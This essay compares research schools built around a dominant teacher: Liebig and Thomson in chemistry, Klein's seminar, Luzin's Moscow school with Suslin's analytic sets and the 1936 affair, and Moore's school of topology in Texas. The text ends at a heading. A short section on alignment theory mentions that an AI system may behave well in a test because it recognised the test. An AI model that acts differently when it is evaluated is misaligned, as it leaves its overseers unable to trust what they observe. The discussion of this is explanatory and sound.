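# Research schools built around one teacher in mathematics, philosophy and AI alignment theory

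## What a research school is and how to judge one

A research school is a group of researchers who share problems, methods and standards learned from a common teacher, usually in one place. The textbook example is the chemistry laboratory that Justus Liebig opened in 1824 at the University of Giessen in Germany. Students there first learned to analyse and prepare compounds, then did their own research under Liebig's general supervision. Mathematics and philosophy have had similar schools, with a regular seminar in place of the laboratory. Many of these had a dominant teacher who decided which problems, terms and results counted.

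Historians came to the subject late. Servos (1993), in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, traces the modern use of the phrase to a 1969 book review, and its popularity largely to J. B. Morrell's article *The Chemist Breeders* (1972). Morrell compared Liebig with Thomas Thomson, who ran a teaching laboratory in Glasgow in the same decades, to work out what a school of that period needed in order to flourish. The director needed a programme of work too large for one person, a reputation that matched his ambitions, and a steady supply of keen students. The field had to be new or growing, and the school needed techniques simple, fast and reliable enough for ordinary students to get publishable results. It also needed somewhere to publish, ideally a journal that the director controlled. Charisma helped, and so did university funding, because without that funding a popular laboratory could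 ruin the professor who paid for it.

Morrell called this a conjectural model, and much of it depends on the condition about technique. Only a few of the best chemists in Europe could analyse organic compounds accurately until Liebig perfected an apparatus for burning them and measuring what came off. With it, a student of average talent could do the same, and Giessen became what Morrell calls a "knowledge factory". Liebig met most of the other conditions too. From 1839 the fee was 78 florins (less than £7) for eight or nine months of full-time training, a student could leave with a doctorate, and Liebig often found posts for the better ones.

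Thomson had fewer of these advantages, and his unreliable results were a worse problem. In 1825 he published a book that used ten years of his own measurements and about five years of his pupils' to argue that the atomic weights of the elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. A friend found errors in his specific gravities that same year. Two years later Jacob Berzelius, then the leading analytical chemist in Europe, wrote that Thomson must have performed many of the fundamental experiments at his writing desk. Thomson denied it, but other chemists' measurements later confirmed that his results were unreliable. British and American chemists still used his atomic weights for about ten years. By the 1830s he was sending his better pupils to Liebig.

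Historians usually quote Gerald Geison's 1981 definition of research schools as small groups of mature scientists who pursue a "reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students, in the same institution and in constant contact. The definition doesn't require a single master, so a school built around a dominant teacher is a special case. The term is also used well beyond the groups it fits. Servos, introducing a volume of essays on research schools, notes that several contributors had trouble fitting their material into the category and that most had to stretch or qualify it. Carneiro (1992), in *The Research School of Chemistry of Adolphe Wurtz, Paris, 1853-1884*, warns against the opposite temptation to trim a case until it fits Morrell's model and lose whatever was peculiar to it.

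### From the laboratory to the seminar

Part of Morrell's list depends on apparatus, and a mathematician or philosopher has no combustion tube to hand to a new student. Some teachers found a substitute. R. L. Moore built a school in Texas in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching and bending. In 1916 he published a set of axioms with fifty-two theorems proved from them, and he had generations of students prove those theorems for themselves. According to Lewis, in *The Beginnings of the R. L. Moore School of Topology*, a course in calculus could be enough preparation, so a beginner could get to research fairly quickly.

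In most of mathematics, students take longer to reach the frontier. According to a statement on graduate programmes from the Joint Mathematics Meetings, they need two to three years of courses first, and a mathematician's adviser plays a different role from a laboratory scientist's. A chemist with a large research programme needs many assistants, but it is much less obvious that a mathematician does. Leopold Kronecker, a leading figure in Berlin in the nineteenth century, thought that mathematicians did not need schools and that working together would hold the subject back. His contemporary Felix Klein disagreed, and by 1872 he was writing that he wanted to recreate a "school of geometrical production" he had known under his own teacher. Both views appear in Ciesielska and Tobies (2023), *Mini-Workshop*, a report on Klein's foreign students.

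Klein ran his school through a seminar, a regular meeting where members present and criticise work and newcomers learn the school's standards. He chose the topics and assigned the reading. When Georges Brunel came to Leipzig from Paris for the academic year 1880–81, Klein told him to speak on Bernhard Riemann's way of classifying surfaces by their genus (roughly, the number of holes) and gave him the literature to prepare from. By the following summer Brunel was lecturing the seminar on Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets, which was still little known in France. We know this because Klein kept written records of the talks, which fill 29 volumes. Most seminars leave far fewer records. According to *Making Mathematics in an Oral Culture* (2004), what people said often mattered more than what they wrote at Göttingen, where Klein later taught alongside David Hilbert. *Mathematical Schools,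 Communities, and Networks* (2008) points out that histories of finished theorems reveal little about how mathematicians passed on their knowledge.

The usual explanation of what students learn from a teacher in person, but not from printed papers, is tacit knowledge. The phrase is associated with the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi and means skill that its owner cannot fully put into words. Servos reports, with approval, Kathryn Olesko's serious criticism in *Tacit knowledge and school formation* (1993) that this explanation only names what needs explaining. He guesses that technique is only a small part of what passes from teacher to student, and he puts more weight on guidance about how a discipline's problems fit together and on the enthusiasm to persevere. That guess suits mathematics and philosophy rather well, since neither depends on manual skill. It also makes it easier to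 study what teachers pass on, because a historian can often find out which problems a teacher assigned and which results the teacher praised or ignored.

A teacher shapes a research school through problems, vocabulary and taste. One of Moore's problems was the fifteenth theorem in his paper, which states that any two points of a domain (roughly, a region all in one piece) can be joined by a continuous arc that stays inside the domain and does not cross itself. Students had to prove it without looking at the paper, and by all accounts this was where the weaker ones failed. Vocabulary also determines who gets the credit. When Henri Poincaré named a class of functions "Fuchsian" after Lazarus Fuchs, Klein protested to his seminar that the fundamental idea was Riemann's, and in 1882 he rejected the name in print. Taste is a learned sense of which problems, definitions and proofs are worth having,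 and members of a school apply it without stating rules. Moore would not use a special symbol where plain words would do, and his students came to write the same way, while Polish topologists working on much the same questions invented notation freely. Both groups proved good theorems, so we cannot tell from their results which group was right about symbols.

### Praise and insult

Servos collects many attacks that scientists made on "schools" around 1900. The British chemist Henry Armstrong, for example, wrote that the followers of Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, regarded "all unbelievers as heretics worthy of the stake". Sociologists later made similar criticisms. In 1972 Diana Crane described a school as a group whose disciples accept a leader's ideas uncritically and reject validation from outside, and who may found a journal to avoid referees. In an article published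 the same year, Morrell counted control of a journal among the best assets a school could have. I think both were right about any journal edited by the school's teacher, because it gets both good and bad work into print quickly.

Calling a group a "school" can be respectful or disparaging. Lewis cites a standard German treatise of 1935 that refers respectfully to Moore's "American school", while at Princeton Solomon Lefschetz joked about it. Orain's *Les Écoles en sciences de l'homme*, a study of the word in the human sciences, finds that dominant groups tend to use it as a stigma, implying that they do science while the others merely belong to a school. The others sometimes use the word to their own advantage. In the 1880s the physician Hippolyte Bernheim and his allies in provincial Nancy disagreed with opponents in Paris about hypnotism. They promoted a "Nancy school" and contrasted it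 with a "Salpêtrière school", named after the Paris hospital, which presented the two sides as equals. The word alone is therefore weak evidence about the quality of anyone's work.

### Tests of success and failure

Better evidence comes from what people outside the school do with its results. Members of a school routinely cite one another, so a big enough group can look important on its own citations alone. In the mid-1930s, Moore compiled a list of papers that cited him, leaving out those by his own students but keeping those by his students' students. Lewis thinks he may have been answering the charge that his importance rested on his own school's citations. Philosophy has few theorems to borrow, so the equivalent evidence there is that people who never met the teacher use an argument or a distinction from the school.

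A second test is branching, which means students leaving the teacher's problems to open subjects of their own. Branching is a better test than the length of a lineage, the chain of teachers and students that descends from a founder, because a lineage can continue for generations while everyone in it works on the same problems. Liebig's school passes this test because it produced August Kekulé, one of the founders of structural chemistry. Kekulé studied under Liebig but declined an assistantship with him, learned from three other chemists, and later told his own students to free themselves from "the spirit of the school".

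A school can also be judged by whether anyone catches its errors. An outside check is a person or standard beyond the teacher's control that can show a result or a direction to be wrong. Berzelius was one for Thomson, and the chemists who remeasured the atomic weights were a more decisive one. Mathematics should be the safest field, because in principle any competent reader can check a proof, but in practice the reader has to know the school's vocabulary and fill the gaps that members fill from habit. A wrong direction is harder to catch than a wrong proof, because every theorem may be correct even if the subject leads nowhere.

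The last test is whether the school survives its teacher, which depends on passing leadership to others. Thomson failed this test outright. In 1846 he tried hard to have his nephew and favourite pupil succeed him at Glasgow, but the chair went to a pupil of Liebig's.

Survival must be interpreted carefully, though, because only some of the ways a school can end reflect badly on its teacher. A school stagnates when its members keep working but other researchers no longer find their results fruitful. War, politics or the closing of an institution can dissolve a school even when it is doing its best work. A school is absorbed when the wider field adopts its ideas so thoroughly that nobody needs its name any more, which is closer to success than failure. From a distance the three endings look alike, since in each the seminar stops meeting or the name drops out of use. A school's decline can also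 have more than one of these causes. The Polish school of topology lost ground internationally after the 1930s, and the Second World War is the obvious cause, but two historians whom Lewis cites suspect that earlier choices about what to work on also played some part.

### Limits of the evidence

Hardly anyone writes the history of a seminar that met for ten years under a forceful professor and produced nothing, and there may have been a great many of those. So if several celebrated schools had a dominant teacher, that does not show that a dominant teacher makes success more likely. One would also need to know how many obscure failures had one. Morrell's article is valuable partly because it includes a less successful school, Thomson's. Servos also worries that historians are drawn to ambitious disciples and their feuds because they like conflict and a good story.

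The other difficulty is that much of the record consists of memoirs, obituaries and interviews by students who loved the teacher or people the teacher had hurt. An archive on Moore's school holds more than a hundred recorded interviews and talks, made with support from a foundation that also promotes his way of teaching. Students who dropped out and forgot about him are unlikely to be well represented there, though that is no reason to disbelieve the people who were recorded. Schools also look tidier in retrospect than they were. Orain describes how a 1987 book by the sociologist Lee Harvey rebutted five common beliefs about the Chicago school of sociology, including that its members were hostile to statistics. Where documents from the time survive, such as Klein's seminar books, they help correct these distortions.

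### Alignment theory

Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One part of it, agent foundations, seeks a mathematical account of reasoning, goals and decisions in agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring something about. Many researchers run experiments on existing AI models, but the theory's central claims often concern systems more capable than any available for study. A system that behaves well in a test may also have recognised the test, rather than have the intended goals. Proofs help only partly, because a correct theorem about an idealised agent may not describe the neural network that somebody trains. Berzelius's contemporaries could check Thomson's results by weighing his salts again, but for many claims in alignment theory nobody has yet worked out an equivalent measurement.

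## Luzin's school in Moscow, 1914 to 1936

Nikolai Luzin (1883–1950) returned to Moscow in 1914 after more than three years in Göttingen and Paris, and began teaching at the university that autumn. By January 1917, four of his students had published new results in Paris. By the early 1930s, his students, and theirs, were working on probability, topology, number theory, functional analysis and logic, and Moscow was one of the world's main centres of mathematics. Mikhail Lavrentiev, one of them, called this a chain reaction. In July 1936, several of the same students went before a commission of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and accused Luzin of stealing his pupils' work, among other things.

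Luzin worked on the theory of functions of a real variable, which Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue had recently built in France on Cantor's theory of infinite sets. The theory deals with functions too irregular for ordinary calculus, and its main tool is measure, which extends the idea of length from intervals to very complicated sets of points. Demidov (2014), in *The Origins of the Moscow School of the Theory of Functions*, attributes the choice of subject partly to rivalry. Mathematicians in St Petersburg looked down on Moscow and cared mostly about mathematics with applications, so ambitious Muscovites wanted a field that Petersburg mathematicians had left alone. In a popular anecdote, the Petersburg academician Vladimir Steklov leafed through Luzin's thesis, found few formulas and decided that it was philosophy.

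### The seminar

Luzin's teacher, Dmitri Egorov, had arranged Luzin's years abroad. In the spring of 1914 Egorov ran a seminar on the theory of functions, with the students in six small groups. One student, Dmitri Menshov, later thought Egorov had been preparing an audience for Luzin. Neretin (2017), in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders*, suspects this was only Menshov's guess, though Luzin did have an audience. The next year Luzin printed his thesis, *The Integral and the Trigonometric Series*, which became the school's programme. It set out what mathematicians did and did not understand and which problems looked solvable, and it often only sketched the proofs. Egorov thought it contained enough material for two theses. The university gave Luzin a doctorate without requiring a master's degree first.

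Luzin gave out problems in conversation. Pavel Aleksandrov, aged 18, went up to him after a lecture to ask what to study next, and never forgot how attentive and respectful Luzin was. Luzin asked questions until he knew what suited Aleksandrov, then described the main directions open to him and tactfully steered him towards one. In 1916–17 Luzin lectured without preparation on topology, a subject far from his own work. He brought a condensed memoir by a Polish mathematician and tried to prove its theorems on the spot, and the students helped him rebuild the arguments. Menshov remembered feeling like a co-author of the course.

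Luzin told newcomers that Egorov made the final assessment of any result, but according to Lavrentiev they soon realized that Egorov's role was formal and Luzin's substantive. Luzin sent the finished notes to Jacques Hadamard in Paris for the *Comptes Rendus* of the French Academy of Sciences. Notes there usually omitted full proofs, so the Academy published the work of unknown young Muscovites largely on Luzin's word. This gave him much of what Morrell thought a director gained from controlling a journal, except that the French specialists could read everything and object.

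The first notes came out in 1916. Aleksandr Khinchin generalised a recent extension of Lebesgue's integral. Menshov built a trigonometric series whose coefficients are not all zero but which adds up to zero everywhere outside a set of measure zero. Aleksandrov and Mikhail Suslin, whose results are described next, had entered the university only in September 1913. Neretin gives Luzin much of the credit for this speed, but also thinks the subject helped because it required a sharp mind but little training. Liebig's apparatus had similarly helped chemistry students in Giessen produce results quickly.

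### Suslin and the analytic sets

In 1916 Luzin asked Suslin, who came from a peasant family in Saratov province, to read critically a paper that Lebesgue had published in 1905. Part of it concerned Borel sets. On a line, these are all the sets that one can build from intervals by repeating three operations: joining countably many sets (sets that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on), keeping only the points that countably many sets have in common, and taking everything outside a set. Repeating the operations once for every whole number does not produce all the Borel sets, and Lebesgue had shown that the process must continue through Cantor's transfinite numbers. Borel sets in the plane come from rectangles in the same way. Before 1916, mathematicians generally believed that every set they would meet in ordinary analysis was a Borel set.

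The projection of a plane set onto the horizontal axis is the set of all numbers x for which some point (x, y) lies in the plane set. Lebesgue stated that the projection of a Borel set is always a Borel set. One would expect to prove this by checking it for rectangles and then showing that it stays true after each operation used to build Borel sets. Unions cause no trouble, since the projection of a union is the union of the projections. For intersections, Lebesgue relied on a lemma he thought obvious, that if each set in a sequence contains the next, the projection of their intersection is the intersection of their projections.

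The lemma is false. Let E₁ be the points of the plane with y greater than 1, E₂ those with y greater than 2, and so on. Each of these half-planes has the whole axis as its shadow, so the common part of the shadows is the whole axis. But no number y is greater than every whole number, so the half-planes have no point in common, and the shadow of their common part is empty.

Lebesgue's readers had apparently missed the mistake Suslin found for ten years. The Russian authorities had interned the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński when the war began, and Egorov had helped to bring him to Moscow. Sierpiński was present when Suslin told Luzin about the mistake. He recalled that Luzin took the student seriously and confirmed it.

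A hole in a proof does not make the theorem false, so Suslin still had to find a Borel set whose shadow is not Borel. He used an operation that Aleksandrov had just invented. Choose a closed set (an interval with its endpoints is a simple example) for every finite string of whole numbers, and write X(k₁, …, kₙ) for the set that goes with the string k₁, …, kₙ. An infinite sequence k₁, k₂, k₃, … then picks out a chain of sets X(k₁), X(k₁, k₂), X(k₁, k₂, k₃) and so on. Keep the points that lie in every set of the chain. Do this for every infinite sequence and join all the results together:

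⋃ ⋂ₙ X(k₁, …, kₙ), where the union runs over all infinite sequences k₁, k₂, k₃, …

There are uncountably many infinite sequences, so the last step goes beyond the Borel operations. Aleksandrov had proved that a single use of this operation can produce any Borel set, and that every uncountable set it produces contains a perfect set, which is a non-empty closed set without isolated points. A perfect set has as many points as the whole line, so every uncountable Borel set does too. This confirmed, for Borel sets, Cantor's continuum hypothesis that every infinite set of points on the line is either countable or as large as the line.

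Suslin proved that Aleksandrov's operation produces exactly the shadows of Borel sets, and that some of these are not Borel. Luzin later named all these shadows analytic sets. The modern proof that some analytic sets are not Borel starts by building an analytic set U in the plane whose horizontal slices include every analytic set on the line. Let A be the set of all x for which the point (x, x) lies in U. This set is also analytic. If its complement were analytic too, it would be the slice of U at some height a, so a number x would lie outside A exactly when (x, a) lies in U. In particular, a would lie outside A exactly when (a, a) lies in U. But by the definition of A, (a, a) lies in U exactly when a lies in A. This is a contradiction, so the complement of A is not analytic. The complement of a Borel set is Borel, and every Borel set is analytic, so A is not Borel.

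Luzin sent Suslin's note to Paris with one of his own, which proved that every analytic set is measurable. Sierpiński, who had read Suslin's manuscript straight after Luzin and knew how much Luzin had helped with it, thought "Suslin–Luzin sets" would be the fair name. Suslin's note was the only paper on the subject he published in his lifetime. During the civil war he followed Luzin to a new institute in Ivanovo-Voznesensk, left after a quarrel and died of typhus in his home village in 1919. Neretin writes that the quarrel was with Luzin. Lorentz (2002), in *Mathematics and Politics in the Soviet Union from 1928 to 1953*, writes that Suslin's main conflict was with the institute's rector, but that he alienated Luzin as well.

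### Questions that the axioms leave open

After 1917 Luzin almost stopped working on functions of a real variable and moved to descriptive set theory, the study of sets that can be built from simple ones by definite operations. He and Sierpiński studied the projective sets, which are obtained from analytic sets by alternately taking complements and projecting, finitely many times. They wanted to know whether these sets behave as well as analytic sets do, and in particular whether every uncountable projective set contains a perfect set and whether every projective set has a measure. They could not answer the first question even for complements of analytic sets. For projections of those complements, they could not answer the second question either.

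In 1925 Luzin wrote in the *Comptes Rendus* that nobody knew the answers for projective sets and nobody ever would. *Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin at the crossroads of the dramatic events* (Demidov, 2021) quotes a similar remark he made about the continuum problem at a congress in Moscow in 1927. Luzin thought that the number of points on the line had one definite value, but that finding it might be "impossible for us human beings".

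He had no proof of this, and logicians had not yet developed the tools for one. A statement is independent if the accepted axioms can neither prove nor refute it. For set theory, the accepted axioms are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the axiom of choice. Logicians usually prove independence by describing two mathematical universes in which all the axioms hold, one where the statement is true and one where it is false. If the axioms proved the statement, it would be true in both.

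Kurt Gödel found one of the two universes in 1938. It contains only sets that one can define, stage by stage, from sets built earlier. In that universe, some analytic set has an uncountable complement that contains no perfect set, and some projective set one level further up has no measure. Gödel announced this without details, and Petr Novikov, one of Luzin's later students, published proofs in 1951. Robert Solovay found the opposite universe in the 1960s using forcing, a technique Paul Cohen had invented to show that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis. In Solovay's universe, every projective set has a measure, and every uncountable one contains a perfect set. Solovay had to assume that ZFC stays consistent when one adds an inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinity. Saharon Shelah later showed that the result on measure requires this assumption.

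The University of Seville's *Luzin and the Soviets* concludes that Luzin was right in the sense that ZFC does not settle his questions, but his "never" was a stronger claim. Set theorists have since studied axioms asserting that still larger infinities exist, and in the 1980s Donald Martin and John Steel proved from such axioms that all projective sets are as well behaved as analytic ones. Anyone who accepts those axioms has the answers Luzin thought were out of reach, but the axioms are not part of ZFC, and mathematicians disagree about whether they are true.

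From the mid-1920s, the central problems of Luzin's programme could not be settled from the accepted axioms, but nobody at the time could distinguish them from problems that were merely hard. Luzin had already given Aleksandrov one such problem, the continuum problem, after Aleksandrov's success with Borel sets. Aleksandrov failed to solve it, since it cannot be settled from ZFC alone, and he left mathematics for a while to work in provincial theatre.

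Descriptive set theory survived all the same. Luzin summarized the school's work in a 1930 book in French, with a preface by Lebesgue, and Novikov and Lyudmila Keldysh continued the subject. Other fields also use it. For example, mathematicians who study measure-preserving transformations want to classify them, treating two as equivalent when a change of coordinates turns one into the other. The set of equivalent pairs is analytic but not Borel, which Neretin takes as a sign that the classification is hopeless.

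### The students leave

The group reunited in Moscow between 1920 and 1922, and its members called it Lusitania. A new generation joined, including Andrei Kolmogorov, Nina Bari, Lazar Lyusternik, Lev Shnirelman, Lavrentiev, Novikov and Keldysh. The older students were already starting their own seminars on other subjects.

Khinchin took measure theory into number theory and then into probability. An endless run of coin tosses, for example, can be written as a string of 0s and 1s, which is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. The probability of an event is then the measure of a set of numbers. In 1924 Khinchin published the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far heads can get ahead of tails. With probability 1, the lead after n tosses comes close to √(2n ln ln n) again and again, but in the long run it never exceeds that amount by any fixed percentage. Kolmogorov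 wrote his first paper on probability with Khinchin, and in 1933 he gave probability its modern axioms, based on measure theory. He later said that their early work on probability used methods from the theory of trigonometric series, which Luzin and his students had developed.

Aleksandrov and Pavel Urysohn turned to topology. Lyusternik recalled that the audience at their joint talk in the spring of 1922 felt it was watching the birth of a new school. Urysohn drowned off Brittany two years later, and Aleksandrov went on to train Lev Pontryagin. Khinchin's number theory seminar attracted Shnirelman and Aleksandr Gelfond. Shnirelman proved that there is a fixed number N such that every whole number above 1 is a sum of at most N primes. In 1934 Gelfond solved one of Hilbert's problems by proving that numbers such as 2 to the power √2 are not roots of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

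Lyusternik and Shnirelman brought topology into the calculus of variations, and Neretin thinks that Moscow's work on functional analysis may have started with this work. Israel Gelfand, a student of Kolmogorov, specialised in functional analysis. Lavrentiev went into complex analysis and fluid dynamics. Kolmogorov's first paper on logic, in 1925, probably came out of discussions in Luzin's seminar about intuitionism, a strict view of what counts as a proof.

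Lyusternik thought such a narrow school produced so much because a high standard in one small area is often a better start for a research centre than a lower standard across a wide one. The coin-tossing example fits this rather well, since Khinchin and Kolmogorov came to probability with better tools than many of the people already working on it.

Luzin often had very good taste in problems. He conjectured that the Fourier series of an integrable function (the sum of sines and cosines that should represent it) converges almost everywhere if the function's square is also integrable. In 1922 Kolmogorov, aged 19, constructed an integrable function whose Fourier series diverges almost everywhere. According to Lorentz, people took this as a first step towards refuting Luzin's conjecture. Lennart Carleson proved the conjecture in 1966. But Luzin also delayed some of Kolmogorov's work. He thought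 the method in Kolmogorov's 1921 and 1922 papers on descriptive set theory was wrong, and left them in his desk until 1926. Aleksandrov eventually got them published.

Neretin judges more harshly that Luzin lost his place as Moscow's intellectual leader in the mid-1920s and did not understand the mathematics that came next. A passage in the 1930 book supports this view. Luzin had found that some constructions become easier if one removes the rational numbers from the line, and he attributed this to a difference in nature between rational and irrational numbers. In their notes to the Russian edition, Novikov and Keldysh pointed out that removing any other countable dense set (one with points in every interval) has the same effect, which a topologist would have seen at once. Neretin suspects that Luzin's quarrel with Aleksandrov had put him off learning topology. Luzin was also abroad for much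 of 1925 to 1930, so he had fewer chances to learn it from his students.

### July 1936

The police arrested Egorov in October 1930, and he died the following September. By then, Lyusternik, Shnirelman, Gelfond and Pontryagin had signed a declaration denouncing him and the "reactionary" professors. Kutateladze quotes the declaration at length in *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia*. Luzin left the university that December and took a post at an aerodynamics institute.

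Luzin's official standing kept rising anyway. He had become a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1929, and the Academy still had only 98 full members at the start of 1936. In March 1935 he became head of its mathematical group, which in effect made him the chief mathematician of the Soviet Union. He also chaired the commission that decided on higher degrees in mathematics. Neretin thinks that Luzin was unfit for this much power and that most Moscow mathematicians resented how he used it.

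On 3 July 1936 the Party newspaper *Pravda* printed an unsigned attack on Luzin. According to Smithies, in *The 1936 Luzin affair*, the article accused him of praising weak work, publishing his best papers abroad and his poorer ones at home, claiming his pupils' results as his own, keeping good young candidates out of the Academy, and holding on to reactionary ideas from tsarist times. It also called him an enemy in a Soviet mask. The Academy set up a commission, which met five times between 7 and 15 July.

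Aleksandrov, Khinchin, Kolmogorov, Lyusternik and Shnirelman all spoke against Luzin, their former teacher. Kutateladze describes Kolmogorov as rather active, while Neretin, working from the same transcript, describes his role as minimal. Aleksandrov made only scientific and ethical charges and several times defended Luzin against political ones. Sergei Bernstein and the naval engineer Aleksei Krylov defended Luzin inside the commission, and Menshov and Bari resisted openly.

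The charge of plagiarism was serious, but the evidence for it was poor. The accusers named Novikov and Lavrentiev among the victims, but neither would join the accusation, although Luzin had offended both. Lebesgue had joked in his preface that Luzin was only happy when he could credit his own discoveries to somebody else. Aleksandrov told the commission that Luzin used this habit to hide his stealing from students, an argument that turned even Luzin's generosity into evidence against him.

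The commission's tone grew harsher over three sessions, and on 11 July Sergei Sobolev, one of the younger mathematicians, raised the question of expelling Luzin from the Academy. Two days later the tone had changed completely. The chairman, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, had apparently spoken to Stalin, who wanted more facts and more academic language. The commission let Luzin off with a warning. He lost his leading posts but stayed in the Academy. He soon headed a department at another Academy institute, his textbooks kept appearing, he was a professor at the university again from 1943 to 1947, and he received a state order in 1945. This record doesn't fit Kutateladze's description of him as an outcast for the remaining fourteen years of his life. But his relations with former students were bad. In 1946, Kolmogorov slapped him in the face after Luzin had spoken against electing Aleksandrov to the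 Academy.

### Who began the attack

Historians disagree about whether the state or the mathematicians started the affair. Adolf Yushkevich argued in 1989 that the government inspired it as a lesson for Soviet intellectuals. Sergei Demidov and Vladimir Esakov took a similar view in the volume that published the transcript. Their main suspect is Ernst Kolman, a Party ideologue who had denounced Luzin in 1931. Smithies thinks Kolman almost certainly wrote the unsigned article, and a reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America finds the evidence for this convincing. *Pravda*'s editor, Lev Mekhlis, wrote to the Party's Central Committee as soon as the article appeared. The sudden change on 13 July is also hard to explain unless somebody above the commission was involved.

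Neretin thinks that Aleksandrov probably started the attack, though he did not write the article. The best evidence is a letter Luzin wrote to Sierpiński in June 1935, a year before the article, saying that Aleksandrov wanted to get into the Academy by having Luzin removed. Sierpiński asked Aleksandrov about it in Moscow that September, and Aleksandrov assured him that Luzin was imagining things. Novikov's son Sergei later recalled that his father's own inquiry had pointed to a letter from Aleksandrov to a well-connected mathematician in Saratov, but this is weaker evidence because it is family memory. Kutateladze also gives Aleksandrov the key role among the students, but says that the Party and the machinery of repression launched the campaign.

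Neretin also compares the two sides by research field. Of the five former students he places on Luzin's side, four still worked on Luzin's subjects. Of the seven he counts as attackers, all but Aleksei Lyapunov had moved to other subjects. Glutsyuk (2022), in *The Case of Academician Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin*, says that Lyapunov took no part in the attack. If so, all the remaining attackers had changed subjects. A dozen people are too few to prove much, and students who had quarrelled with Luzin may have changed subjects for that reason. Still, it is not obvious why a campaign run entirely from above would divide mathematicians by research field.

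The two accounts are easier to combine than either suggests. The letter of 1935 shows that Luzin already feared removal by a colleague a year before the campaign in *Pravda*, and some of the charges could only have come from people who knew the school well. But Aleksandrov could not have ordered that campaign by himself, and neither he nor Luzin's defenders could have ended it in two days. The University of Seville's account suggests that the police pressured Aleksandrov over his homosexuality, which was then a crime, but it offers no documents. Lorentz adds that the hearings won Moscow's mathematicians the Party's trust and relative safety during the terror that followed, although nobody in July 1936 could have known how bad the terror would be.

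### Was the break-up good for mathematics?

Neretin regards the school's decay between 1922 and 1930 as natural and positive, apart from the unusually heated quarrels. The results mostly support his view. The work in probability and topology would be enough to justify the departures, and the independence proofs show that students who stayed with the hardest questions about projective sets could not have answered them from the usual axioms. That was not why the others left, since Aleksandrov and Urysohn had gone by 1922, three years before Luzin's prediction. Kutateladze claims that the students' breakthroughs rested on rejecting Luzin's ideas. This is true of Luzin's problems and his views on foundations, but Kolmogorov's account of his work on probability shows how much the students kept of Luzin's methods.

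It is harder to say how much of the success the break-up caused, because any of several other developments might have produced new subjects without it. The revolution had opened the university to people the old rules had kept out, such as young Jews from the provinces. Egorov ran Moscow mathematics capably through the 1920s, and Aleksandrov and Urysohn learned a great deal on visits to Göttingen. Technical institutes offered mathematicians jobs that did not depend on Luzin's goodwill.

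There is also little sign that the hostility helped. Lavrentiev moved as far from Luzin's subjects as anyone, but he refused to join the attack and later chaired the committee that published Luzin's collected works. Khinchin's move to probability and number theory caused no dramatic break at the time, and Neretin thinks it mattered as much to mathematics as Aleksandrov's did. Kolmogorov became head of the Academy's mathematicians in 1939. He made peace with Luzin's memory only in 1983, the year after Aleksandrov died, when Soviet mathematicians began three years of celebrating Luzin's centenary.

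## R. L. Moore's school of topology in Texas

Robert Lee Moore (1882–1974) taught for nine years at the University of Pennsylvania and then, from 1920 to 1969, at the University of Texas, where he trained most of his fifty doctoral students. He published the axioms behind his topology course in 1916. His subject, like Luzin's, grew out of Cantor's set theory, but he taught it differently. Moore started his students on theorems he had already proved and would not show them the proofs, whereas Luzin gave students open problems and discussed their attempts with them.

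Moore had learned mathematics in much the same way. As a teenager he worked through a calculus textbook with the proofs covered, uncovering a line only when he was stuck. At the University of Texas his teacher, George Halsted, asked him whether an axiom in David Hilbert's new system of geometry followed from the others. Moore proved that it did. Halsted hadn't told him that E. H. Moore of Chicago, who was no relation, had recently published a proof. The student's proof was neater, but it appeared in an article under Halsted's name, and the student later had to explain that the result was his own. Lewis sees the beginnings of Moore's teaching in this episode, including his insistence that credit for a proof should go to one person.

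### A plane without distances

Topologists ignore distance and straightness because stretching and bending change both. Moore's 1916 paper therefore describes the plane with only two undefined terms, "point" and "region", and defines everything else using them. For example, a point P is a limit point of a set if every region that contains P also contains a point of the set other than P.

Timorin (2010) gives two axioms for the sphere that are close to Moore's description and easier to state. The first is that every loop that does not cross itself cuts the space into exactly two connected pieces and is the whole boundary of each. The second is that some countable collection of such pieces determines the topology. Any space that satisfies both axioms, along with a few general conditions such as being connected, can be stretched and bent into a sphere.

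Moore's paper contains three systems of axioms. In 1919 he proved that any space satisfying either of the first two is topologically the ordinary plane. The third is weaker and also admits spaces whose topology cannot be defined by a distance. His 1932 book, *Foundations of Point Set Theory*, starts from a more general axiom and reaches the plane and the sphere only in its last few pages.

Theorem 15, which decided most students' futures, states that any two points A and B of a domain can be joined by an arc. In the ordinary plane the proof is fairly easy. The points of the domain that can be reached from A in a finite number of straight steps form an open set, and so do the points that can't. A domain is in one piece, so it cannot split into two open parts, and every point can therefore be reached. Moore's students could not use straight steps. The usual proof from axioms like his builds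 a chain of small overlapping regions from A to B, then a chain of smaller regions inside the first, and so on. The arc consists of the points common to all the chains. The difficulty is to make each chain run through the previous one in order, because a chain that doubles back can leave loops or thick parts in the limit.

In *Robert Lee Moore, 1882-1974*, an obituary of his former teacher, Raymond Wilder (1976) called the ability to prove Theorem 15 a sort of "open sesame" to work on a doctorate. Saying that a student had proved it was also enough to get him into a university where one of Moore's former students taught.

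### The rules of the class

Moore designed his rules to keep students from seeing other people's proofs. He forbade them to read about the subject, discuss the problems with each other outside class or ask other professors for help. In class, a student presented a proof at the blackboard while the others looked for mistakes. If the student got stuck, another took over. Moore once asked a prospective student, "What does information amount to compared to power?" He discouraged applicants who already knew some topology.

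This required unusual control over a department. Moore virtually forbade students in his first topology course to take any other course with related material. Wilder also recalled that Moore let nobody else at Texas teach courses in his field, though Wilder thought professors at other universities had similar policies then. Lewis suggests that Moore needed a university like Texas, respectable but without famous senior mathematicians who might compete for students. Two colleagues, H. J. Ettlinger and H. S. Wall, cooperated with him and shared information about promising students.

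The rule about credit affected how the school published. Moore wrote only one joint paper, with his first doctoral student, John Kline. The rule probably also prevented quarrels. The whole class had seen each proof written on the board, so it would have been hard to make the kind of accusation that Luzin's students made in 1936.

### Fifty students

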